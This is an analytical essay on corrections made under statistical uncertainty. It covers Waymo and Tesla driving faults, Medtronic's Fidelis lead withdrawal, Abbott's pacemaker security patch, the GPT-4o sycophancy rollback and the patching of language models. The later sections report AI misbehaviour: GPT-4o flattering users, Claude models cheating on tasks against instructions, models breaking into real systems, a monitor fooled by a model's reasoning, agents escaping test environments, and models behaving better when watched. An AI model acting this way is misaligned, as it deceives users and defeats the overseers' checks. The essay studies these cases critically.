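Tesla corrected a comparable behavior in 2022, although it told NHTSA that it knew of no related crashes or injuries. A test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when they detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal. After meeting with NHTSA that January, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

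Tesla had designed its cars to roll through stop signs, so nobody had to measure how often they did it. Engineers could switch the feature off, and there was little doubt that this would work. Waymo's engineers were trying to remove a behavior that nobody had intended, and could be sure of success only after watching the cars for a long time. Tesla's correction was still not especially quick. Drivers had been using the feature since October 2020.

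California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban followed incidents that also involved no reported injuries. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department based its decision on repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, not on a crash rate.

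Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Freeway service had been available in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and this was the second halt of the year. The cars stayed on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Some freeway passengers will have switched to human drivers, so this restriction may also reduce safety, but others can make the same trip in a Waymo by a slower route.

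The statistical evidence in California was no stronger than in Austin. One important difference was that the department controlled Waymo's permit, so it could impose the restriction, and Waymo now has to satisfy the department before its cars return to the state's freeways. The Austin school district could fine Waymo for each violation but could only ask the company to stop running its cars at school hours.

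## Heart devices: a recall without a significant difference, and a patch with its own risk

In October 2007 Medtronic, an American maker of heart devices, withdrew its Sprint Fidelis wire even though it reported no statistically significant difference from an older model. It could have used that result to defend the wire, much as Waymo defended its cars with a comparison that favored them. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the wires, and a cardiologist had warned the company about them eight months before the withdrawal. The decision was harder for patients who already had the wire, because taking it out could kill them.

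### How a broken wire causes shocks

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest and gives the heart an electric shock if its rhythm becomes dangerously fast. A wire called a lead carries signals from the heart to the device and shocks back. Medtronic's Fidelis lead was unusually thin, and according to NEJM Clinician, a news service for doctors, it soon became the company's best-selling ICD lead.

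If the part of the lead that senses the heartbeat breaks, the device can register electrical noise as a racing heart and shock a patient whose heart is beating normally. If the high-voltage part breaks, the device may be unable to deliver a shock the patient needs. About 90% of the fractures that Medtronic found in returned Fidelis leads were in the sensing part.

### Six failures at one hospital

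Robert Hauser and his colleagues at the Minneapolis Heart Institute noticed that Fidelis leads were failing more often than they expected. The institute stopped implanting the leads in January 2007, and Hauser contacted Medtronic in early February, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter Urging an Investigation of Medtronic Defibrillator Recall* (2007).

Hauser's team published its figures that year in *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead*. The institute had implanted 583 Fidelis leads since September 2004 and 285 of Medtronic's older Sprint Quattro leads since November 2001. Six Fidelis leads had failed, 4 to 23 months after surgery, and five of the six patients had received several needless shocks. The difference in lead survival between the two models was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

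A simple count of failures would not have shown this, even if no Quattro lead had failed, because six failures scattered at random among the 868 leads would all have been in Fidelis leads about 9% of the time. The researchers used survival analysis, which also accounts for how long each lead has been in place. The institute had been using the Quattro for almost three years longer, so many of those leads had already passed the age at which Fidelis leads were breaking.

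The p-value probably exaggerates the evidence, because the researchers tested the Fidelis after noticing some of the failures they then counted. Even without that problem, a p-value of 0.005 multiplies the odds of a flaw by at most about 14, by the formula given earlier. Someone who had thought a flaw 10% likely should have raised that to at most 61%.

That was still enough to justify halting new implants, because doctors could use the Quattro instead. If a needless halt would do a tenth as much harm as continuing to implant a flawed lead, the cost rule gives a threshold of only 9%. Hauser's team recommended limiting use of the Fidelis until engineers had found and corrected the cause of the failures, but did not recommend routinely replacing leads that still worked.

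Medtronic told doctors in March 2007 that some leads were fracturing in an unusual place, near the tip, and attributed this to how doctors implanted them. At that point, the overall failure rate did not look higher than other leads', according to NEJM Clinician.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives reports of device injuries from manufacturers and hospitals, also had some warning. Public Citizen counted 152 reports of Fidelis injuries in the first two months of 2007, compared with 27 in the same months of 2006. The group conceded that leads become more likely to fail as they age, which explains part of the increase. The number of patients with the lead had grown too.

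### Why Medtronic saw no significant difference

Medtronic had three sources of data on the Fidelis. It followed some patients in its System Longevity Study, monitored about 25,000 leads remotely through its CareLink network, and examined leads that doctors sent back. The table shows failures, calculated from the survival figures in Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Lead Patient Management Recommendations* (2007), the letter announcing the withdrawal. The range for returned leads comes from a later letter (Medtronic, 2008).

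| Lead and data source | Failed within 30 months | Range allowed by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelis, System Longevity Study | 2.3% | 1.0–5.3% |
| Fidelis, CareLink | 2.3% | 1.7–3.1% |
| Fidelis, returned leads | 0.8% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Quattro, System Longevity Study | 0.9% | 0.5–1.7% |

The figure for returned leads is the most precise but the least accurate. Doctors do not send back every broken lead, so Medtronic missed many failures, and the Fidelis looked slightly better than the Quattro in this figure.

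The System Longevity Study's estimate was probably closer to the truth, but its range was wide because few Fidelis leads had been in place for 30 months. If these are the usual 95% ranges, the p-value for the difference between the Fidelis and the Quattro is about 0.07, just short of significance.

In its letter, Medtronic also described the CareLink figure as "not statistically different" from the Quattro's, but this appears to be a mistake. The difference can be significant even though the two ranges touch at 1.7%, because chance is unlikely to push one estimate so far up and the other so far down at the same time. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.006, close to Hauser's. CareLink and the System Longevity Study may not have counted failures in the same way, so Medtronic had some reason to be cautious about comparing their figures.

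Patients also differed between hospitals. VA National Center for Patient Safety (2007), an alert to hospitals for American veterans, cites a Medtronic finding that 98.4% of Fidelis leads survived 30 months in patients aged 58 or older, compared with 97.5% in younger ones, a significant difference. A hospital with many young patients would therefore see more fractures than one that mostly treated elderly veterans, even if their surgeons were equally skilled.

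### Withdrawing the lead anyway

Medtronic stopped distributing the Fidelis on October 15, 2007, and told doctors to return unused leads. By then it had confirmed 665 fractures and identified five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Company spokesman Rob Clark told Quality Digest that the research suggested the Fidelis would prove different from the Quattro over time, and that fractures could cause needless shocks. The magazine also reports that Medtronic considered a problem with the design.

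The company was right about the trend. By August 2008 the System Longevity Study put the failure rate at 4.8% after 39 months, according to The Gray Sheet's *Research In Brief*. A 2024 update to Medtronic's *Potential Conductor Wire Fracture* (2007) estimates that 63.5% of the leads survive 15 years. Some leads of any model fail within 15 years, so the flaw does not account for all of these failures.

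If a recall had required a significant increase in deaths, it might still not have happened. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a comparison that found no difference in survival between Fidelis and Quattro patients after adjustment for other differences between them. A small number of deaths from broken leads would be hard to detect, and much harder to count than needless shocks, because people with ICDs often die of heart disease and doctors rarely check the device afterward.

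Doctors implanted an average of about 7,200 Fidelis leads a month between September 2004 and the withdrawal. At that rate, roughly 60,000 patients received one after Hauser contacted Medtronic. By the company's estimates, the failure rate within 30 months would be 1.4 percentage points higher than if these patients had received a Quattro. That amounts to about 840 extra failures, and more would follow as the leads aged.

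The demand for statistical evidence explains part of this eight-month delay. Medtronic studied another six months of data after its March letter, but it acted without a result it considered significant. It had also blamed the fractures on doctors' technique, which gave it less reason to suspect the lead, and it stood to lose sales of a very popular product.

Other companies have not always acted on such evidence. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate*, a study of the Linox family of ICD leads made by the German company Biotronik, found that these leads also failed unusually often, and more often as they aged. They never had a recall like those of the Fidelis and the Riata, another fault-prone lead.

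### Whether a computer could have noticed sooner

Hauser, Mugglin and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of an Underperforming Implantable Cardiovascular Device*, asked whether automated monitoring would have found the problem earlier. They fed past records from three hospitals into a program called DELTA as if the data were arriving month by month. Of 1,035 Fidelis leads, 84 eventually failed, compared with 23 of 1,675 Quattro leads. Each month the program compared the survival of the two models and raised an alert if the p-value was below 0.05.

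The first alert came in October 2005, two years before the withdrawal, and it persisted in every later month. But only one of 419 Fidelis leads had failed by then, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Circ*. The log-rank test, which DELTA used to compare survival, is unreliable with so few failures. Suppose a fifth of the leads followed to the age at which this one failed were Fidelis leads. If both models were equally likely to fail, a single failure would have a 20% chance of being in a Fidelis lead, yet the standard log-rank formula would give a p-value of about 0.046.

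The researchers also matched Fidelis patients with similar Quattro patients, so differences between the patients were less likely to explain the result. This analysis produced an alert in July 2006, 15 months before the withdrawal. According to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Use of an automated safety surveillance tool could have identified Fidelis lead*, the alert lasted until January 2007 and returned in June. So it was off that spring, when Hauser was publicly warning about the lead.

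DELTA also applied its 5% threshold every month without adjusting for repeated testing. After 20 monthly tests, about a quarter of sound devices would have triggered at least one alert. Wald's test avoids this problem. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) assessed a system that uses a version of Wald's test adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

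Hauser and colleagues also knew which device was flawed before they started. They chose the Fidelis because it had failed and the Quattro because it had performed well. One of the three hospitals was Hauser's own, so the data probably included the failures that had first raised suspicion. Testing the program on one bad device shows that it can detect a flaw, but not how often it would wrongly flag a good device.

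An alert in 2005 would not have led to a withdrawal that year. The researchers called such an alert "hypothesis-generating" and expected further studies. They guessed that doctors would have largely stopped using the Fidelis by early 2007. That would have saved eight or nine months rather than two years, and Medtronic could have saved almost as much time by acting when Hauser first contacted the company.

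Larger databases should make these systems more useful. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017) describes a demonstration that used patient records from about 1,800 hospitals to monitor a device for closing holes in arteries. Monitoring still concerns cardiologists, and Kovacs (2026), in *Cardiovascular Device Safety Can't End at Implantation*, calls for regulators, doctors and manufacturers to reconsider how they work together to keep devices safe throughout their use.

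### Patients who already had the wire

Doctors could stop implanting the Fidelis with little downside for patients, but removing one already in place was a serious operation. Medtronic's 2007 letter cites studies in which between 1.4% and 7.3% of patients who had a lead removed died or needed surgery for a complication. At those rates, removing all 268,000 leads would have caused roughly 3,800 to 19,600 major complications, many of them in patients whose leads would never have broken.

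Leaving the lead in place was safer for most people than removing it. Medtronic estimated in 2008 that even among patients who depended on their device to pace the heart, the risk of critical injury from a fracture was usually below 0.1% over 30 months. Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009) reports that a panel of independent doctors had by then identified 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Four of those deaths were associated with removing the lead.

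As an interim measure, doctors therefore reprogrammed ICDs to wait for a longer run of rapid beats before giving a shock, and turned on an alarm for abnormal electrical resistance in the lead. The VA warned that a longer wait could be dangerous for patients who tended to faint before a shock restored their rhythm. Medtronic calculated that with these settings, only 49% of patients whose leads broke would have more than two days' notice.

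The company then developed the lead integrity alert, which the FDA approved in September 2008. This software checked for abnormal resistance or for signals too rapid to be heartbeats. When it detected either, it made the ICD wait longer before giving a shock and sounded an alarm every four hours. Doctors could load it onto most Medtronic ICDs without surgery.

*Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010) compared 213 patients who had the new alert software with 213 who did not. All had lead fractures, which engineers confirmed after surgeons removed the leads. Needless shocks affected 38% of patients with the software and 70% of those without it, a relative reduction of 46% (95% confidence interval, 34% to 55%).

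Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them could explain some of this. For instance, patients who received the software might also have had more attentive doctors. But Hauser's hospital found a similar pattern. Among its patients with failed leads, a needless shock was the first sign of trouble for 69% of the 26 without the alert and 17% of the 23 with it, according to The Gray Sheet. About a third of patients whose alarm sounded did not hear it immediately.

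The alert also raised false alarms. DAIC (2008), a cardiology magazine, reports that in an analysis of about 16,000 patients, 81% of alerts pointed to a fracture or a connection problem that required surgery. There was one false alarm for every 372 patient-years of monitoring. At that rate, 250,000 patients with the software would have about 670 false alarms a year. A false alarm can cause worry, an urgent hospital visit and perhaps a needless operation, but it is much less dangerous than removing every lead.

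### A patch for an attack nobody had seen

In August 2017 the FDA and the device maker Abbott asked doctors to consider a security patch for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. There were no known injuries, so nobody could have waited for statistical significance. According to The Washington Times (2017), researchers had first raised concerns about the pacemakers roughly a year earlier, before Abbott bought their manufacturer, St. Jude Medical.

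The flaw was in the pacemakers' radio link. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government security advisory, explains that an attacker could get past the check on who was sending commands and change the device's settings, or drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. Either attack would take considerable skill, and the attacker would have to be close to the patient. Researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack but had not released the code.

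Abbott's patch made the pacemaker accept commands only from devices that proved they had permission. The patch was legally a recall (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). To get it, a patient had to visit a clinic, where the pacemaker ran for about three minutes in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute.

The FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gives the rates of malfunction that St. Jude had seen in an earlier update. If the new patch went equally well and every patient received it, one would expect:

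| Malfunction | Rate | Expected among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker returns to its old software | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The last figure is uncertain. A rate of 0.003% could come from a single failure in about 33,000 updates. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of dead pacemakers runs from less than one to almost 80.

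### How likely an attack would have to be

Let f be the chance that the patch disables a pacemaker, and a the chance that, without the patch, someone would attack that patient during the pacemaker's remaining life. H is the harm from a disabled pacemaker, A is the harm from an attack, and s is the share of attacks that the patch would stop. The patch does more good than harm if a × s × A is greater than f × H, or

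a > (f / s) × (H / A)

If the patch stops every attack, the threshold depends only on f and on how the two harms compare:

| Harm from an attack | Chance of attack that justifies the patch | Equivalent number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as a disabled pacemaker | 1 in 17,000 | 28 |
| Equally bad | 1 in 33,000 | 14 |
| Ten times as bad | 1 in 330,000 | 1.4 |

An attack would probably be worse than a failed update, because a pacemaker that stops during an update does so in a clinic with staff watching, while an attack could happen far from medical help. The FDA recommended that doctors consider updating the pacemakers of patients who depended on them in a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement available, which lowers H. Including the less serious malfunctions raises the threshold. If losing the settings is a tenth as bad as losing the pacemaker, the threshold in the middle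 row rises from 14 attacks to about 25.

There are no known attacks on the 465,000 patients, so if the risk stays constant, the rule of three suggests an upper limit of about three attacks over another period as long as the one already observed. On that estimate, the patch would do more harm than good unless an attack was about five times as bad as a disabled pacemaker. But the risk could change, because attackers choose when to strike and publishing the code could expose every unpatched pacemaker at once. Some attacks might also be mistaken for ordinary malfunctions. The lack of known attacks is therefore much weaker evidence of future safety than a lack of wire failures would be.

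The decision was therefore a judgment about an unknown probability, and the FDA left it to doctors and patients. It advised them to discuss the patch at the next scheduled visit and not to replace pacemakers as a precaution. Because the updates were spread over many months, early failures could also have revealed a much higher risk than expected before most patients received the patch, though the FDA did not give this as a reason for spreading them out. By the rule of three, 10,000 updates without a complete pacemaker failure would have ruled out a failure rate above 0.03%.

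Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018) reports no serious adverse events from the pacemaker updates. About 0.62% of the devices failed to complete the update and stayed in backup mode, but staff fixed all of them. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the patch at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Abbott would have needed 100,000 updates without a complete failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk of one was below the predicted 0.003%.

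In 2018 Abbott offered a similar patch for its ICDs. It carried an extra risk because the device could not give a lifesaving shock during the three-minute update. For patients whose ICD batteries could run down suddenly, it also brought a more tangible benefit, because the new software made the device vibrate if it detected the problem. Some older models could not accept the patch. Doctors could switch off the radios in those devices instead, but Abbott advised against this for most patients because it would end remote monitoring, which the company linked to better survival.

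### Changing device software without fresh approval

The FDA approved the pacemaker patch before Abbott released it, but many security patches don't need approval first. In its 2016 guidance on the security of devices already in use, the agency calls a risk "controlled" if the remaining danger to patients is acceptably low, and "uncontrolled" if it isn't. A maker can usually patch a controlled risk as a routine improvement, without asking the FDA beforehand.

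An uncontrolled risk requires faster action. Makers normally have to report the correction of such a risk to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce this requirement if they know of no deaths or serious injuries, tell customers about the problem within 30 days, distribute a fix within 60, and belong to a group that shares information about security threats. The guidance advises makers to consider how easily someone could exploit the weakness and how badly a patient could be hurt, because the probability of an attack is hard to estimate. The deadlines run from the day the maker learns of the weakness, so it cannot wait until enough patients have been harmed to allow a comparison.

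These exceptions do not cover every change that a maker calls a security patch. Pacemakers and ICDs are in the FDA's highest risk class, and their makers generally need approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A new version of the software that controls pacing could easily affect either, which may be why the FDA reviewed Abbott's patch.

Congress has since made patching a legal duty under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in 2023. Companies seeking permission to sell a device that can connect to the internet must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. They must provide patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible when a critical weakness could cause an uncontrolled risk.

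For changes that go beyond security, a maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Section 515C of the same law, added in December 2022, lets the maker carry out the changes described in an approved plan without a new application for each one. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks in its guidance that the plan describe the intended changes, give the methods and pass marks for testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

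An ICD maker might, for example, get approval to adjust its lead alert whenever new data become available, provided that each version still detects at least 75% of fractures and raises no more than one false alarm per 300 patient-years. It could then release each passing version without waiting for the FDA, but it would still need time to collect the data and test the software. The company would also have to anticipate the change. In 2004, before anyone knew that the Fidelis would break, Medtronic would have had little reason to include a lead integrity alert in such a plan.

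## GPT-4o: test results preferred to testers' doubts, then a rollback in days

Medtronic withdrew its wire although its comparison with the older wire fell short of statistical significance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after encouraging test results, although some of its own testers thought something was wrong. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses even when these were unwise. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it, but the version it restored was sycophantic too.

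### How OpenAI tested an update

OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company built and checked updates. Engineers trained the model on examples of good answers. They then had it write its own answers, scored them, and adjusted it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

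Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it involved | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | None specifically measured sycophancy |
| "Vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off, but managers gave the numbers more weight |
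| Safety evaluations | Mostly attempts at misuse, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Flattering a well-meaning user is not misuse |
| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI had already published guidelines telling its models not to be sycophantic, so its lack of a sycophancy evaluation is hard to excuse. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

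### Why more data would not have helped

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. One would expect both results from a model that flatters people. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, so the tests favored the behavior that the training had encouraged.

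A larger test would only have made the company more confident that users preferred the new version. Suppose 52% of users prefer it when they see two answers side by side. With 1,000 comparisons, that result is not statistically significant. With 10,000, a result at least as strong would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. But neither test would measure whether the preferred answers were honest or good for the people who received them.

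Part of the problem is who rates the answers. AI researcher John Schulman suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), another researcher's analysis of the episode. For example, someone who asks whether their own business plan is brilliant is a poor judge of the reply, while a stranger might notice the flattery.

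In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Daily use is not clearly a sign that people benefit either. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

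An A/B test could have measured something more relevant. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the normal rate and an update doubled it, a test with 10,000 users on each version would include, on average, about 7 cases on the old version and 14 on the new. At the 5% level, that test would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. With 100,000 users on each, it would almost certainly detect it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI could easily have run a test of that size, but in early 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

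### From the vibe check to the rollback

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. A version that staff called HH won. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A vague complaint about tone would have been easier to dismiss than a report of sycophancy, which the company's own guidelines prohibited.

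OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Staff spent two days monitoring feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday the company had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March.

Late that night, as an interim measure, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. The rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

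On the same Monday, teams met to work out what had gone wrong and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI later said, more cautiously, that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. Either way, the company had decided on the rollback before it knew the root cause.

### More evidence to wait than to reverse

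OpenAI says it had to decide before release whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The burden of proof therefore fell on the testers, who were overruled because they had no measurements to counter the positive test results. After the release, OpenAI rolled the update back without a controlled study showing that it had harmed anyone.

Some of this difference was reasonable. By Sunday the company had complaints from the public as well as a few employees' opinions, and the complaints confirmed what the testers had sensed. But withholding HH would have left people using GG, just as rolling it back did. Since neither step was worse for users, it made little sense to demand much stronger evidence for withholding the update than for rolling it back.

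Releasing an update and watching it is a low-risk test if OpenAI can undo the update within days, but only for flaws that are easy to notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, as saying that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If its flattery had been more skillful, the update might have stayed in use much longer.

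The rollback was also quick for practical reasons. GG had already run for about a month, so OpenAI knew it worked. The model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, whereas Abbott's patients had to visit a clinic for their patch. Because the model had so many users, a flaw visible in ordinary conversation drew many complaints within hours. Public mockery also gave the company a commercial reason to hurry.

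### If the testers had been wrong

Testers also raise false alarms, and nobody has published how often. HH is famous because the testers were right. Outsiders don't hear about updates that testers disliked but users found fine. Lambert says that odd-seeming models are common, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky".

But testers' objections can be worth heeding even if most are false alarms. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers object to 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. They would then object to 35% of all updates, and about three-quarters of those objections would be false alarms. An objection would raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 23%. If delaying an update for a week does a twentieth as much harm as releasing a flawed one, the cost rule justifies a delay when the probability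 of a flaw is above about 5%, provided the company uses the week to look for the flaw.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so with these invented figures, OpenAI would have delayed about two of them. The case for listening to testers is weaker if they object to sound updates almost as often as to flawed ones. OpenAI could find out whether they do by recording each objection before launch and checking later whether it was justified.

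The company could also have measured the problem the testers suspected. If they thought HH agreed too readily, staff could have given HH and GG the same 100 bad ideas and had people judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If GG's replies endorsed 20% of the ideas and HH's endorsed 40%, a test at the 5% level would have had more than a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Surge AI, a data company, later ran a blind comparison of this general kind between GPT-4o and its successor, with 490 evaluators and 850 conversations. A small version would have taken days at most, so asking for statistical confidence about the right question need not have caused a long delay.

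### A promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on qualitative signals or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

There is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests. Its account of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy score that fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had therefore begun to measure sycophancy in A/B tests, the same kind of test that had earlier failed to detect it. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes further evaluations of sensitive conversations, for an October 2025 update on which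 the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly described blocking a launch because of testers' doubts, which is a different step from improving its tests. It delayed a model called Astra in August 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) discusses that delay alongside AI agents that had escaped their test environments, which is a different problem. A company may block an update without telling anyone, so the lack of a public example does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

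The commercial pressure that favored HH continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Lambert had written in the spring that the people who train models' behavior at the leading labs were not concerned with retention. Both may be true, since product managers choose which version to release.

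### The version that stayed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the version OpenAI restored in the rollback. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI had warnings about this behavior before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but GPT-4o remained the default until August, more than four months after GG's release. The company had not been measuring the harm, wanted to keep the model's other improvements, and needed time to build a safer replacement. It does not seem to have spent those months waiting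 for a statistically significant result.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The suits therefore concern the model as a whole, not just the few days when HH was in use.

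By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died that April, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the claims now extend to later models. Eight state attorneys general also sued in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

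OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom went to the hospital and three of whom died. They report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to Raine but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

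ChatGPT is alleged, but not proven, to have caused these crises and deaths. Among 800 million weekly users, some would have had a crisis during a conversation even if the chatbot had behaved perfectly, so 50 cases do not show that crises were more common than expected. But a transcript can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal person dangerous advice, which is reason enough to correct the chatbot. It is harder to determine whether the advice changed what the person did, and courts may have to decide that case by case.

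The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues to avoid the stricter rules of product liability. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

### Protests and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and found the new one cold. After requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and let subscribers use GPT-4o again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

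These protests were evidence that some users had lost something they valued. Some said they felt as if they had lost a friend, and others relied on GPT-4o for creative work. But the protests could not show that the model was good for the users who wanted it back, for the same reason that the A/B tests could not. OpenAI might have kept the model's warmth towards users while removing its tendency to agree with them, and it later offered a choice of personalities.

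OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models now offered what users had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people. The announcement did not present the retirement as a safety measure, and developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products.

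## Showing that a patched language model has stopped misbehaving

OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. More often, a company keeps its model, patches it, and then has to find out whether the patch worked. A few dozen tests can be enough if the misbehavior was common, but it may take hundreds of thousands if it was rare. If the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, more testing may not show whether the patch worked.

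### Four kinds of patch

The quickest patch is usually a change to the system prompt. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and planned to correct the training of later models. Developers who build Fable 5 into their own products write their own system prompts, so this patch does not protect their users.

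Models also disobey prompts. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on computer tasks 31.6% of the time when the prompt told it not to, and the newer Mythos Preview did so 3.8% of the time.

An output filter is a separate program that blocks bad answers or actions. The model does not change, so the behavior returns wherever the filter is off or fails to recognize it. In September 2026 Anthropic tested its filters on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in its coding tools would have blocked two. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the targets were simulated. A stricter filter blocks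 more attacks but also more legitimate requests, such as those from engineers testing their own company's security.

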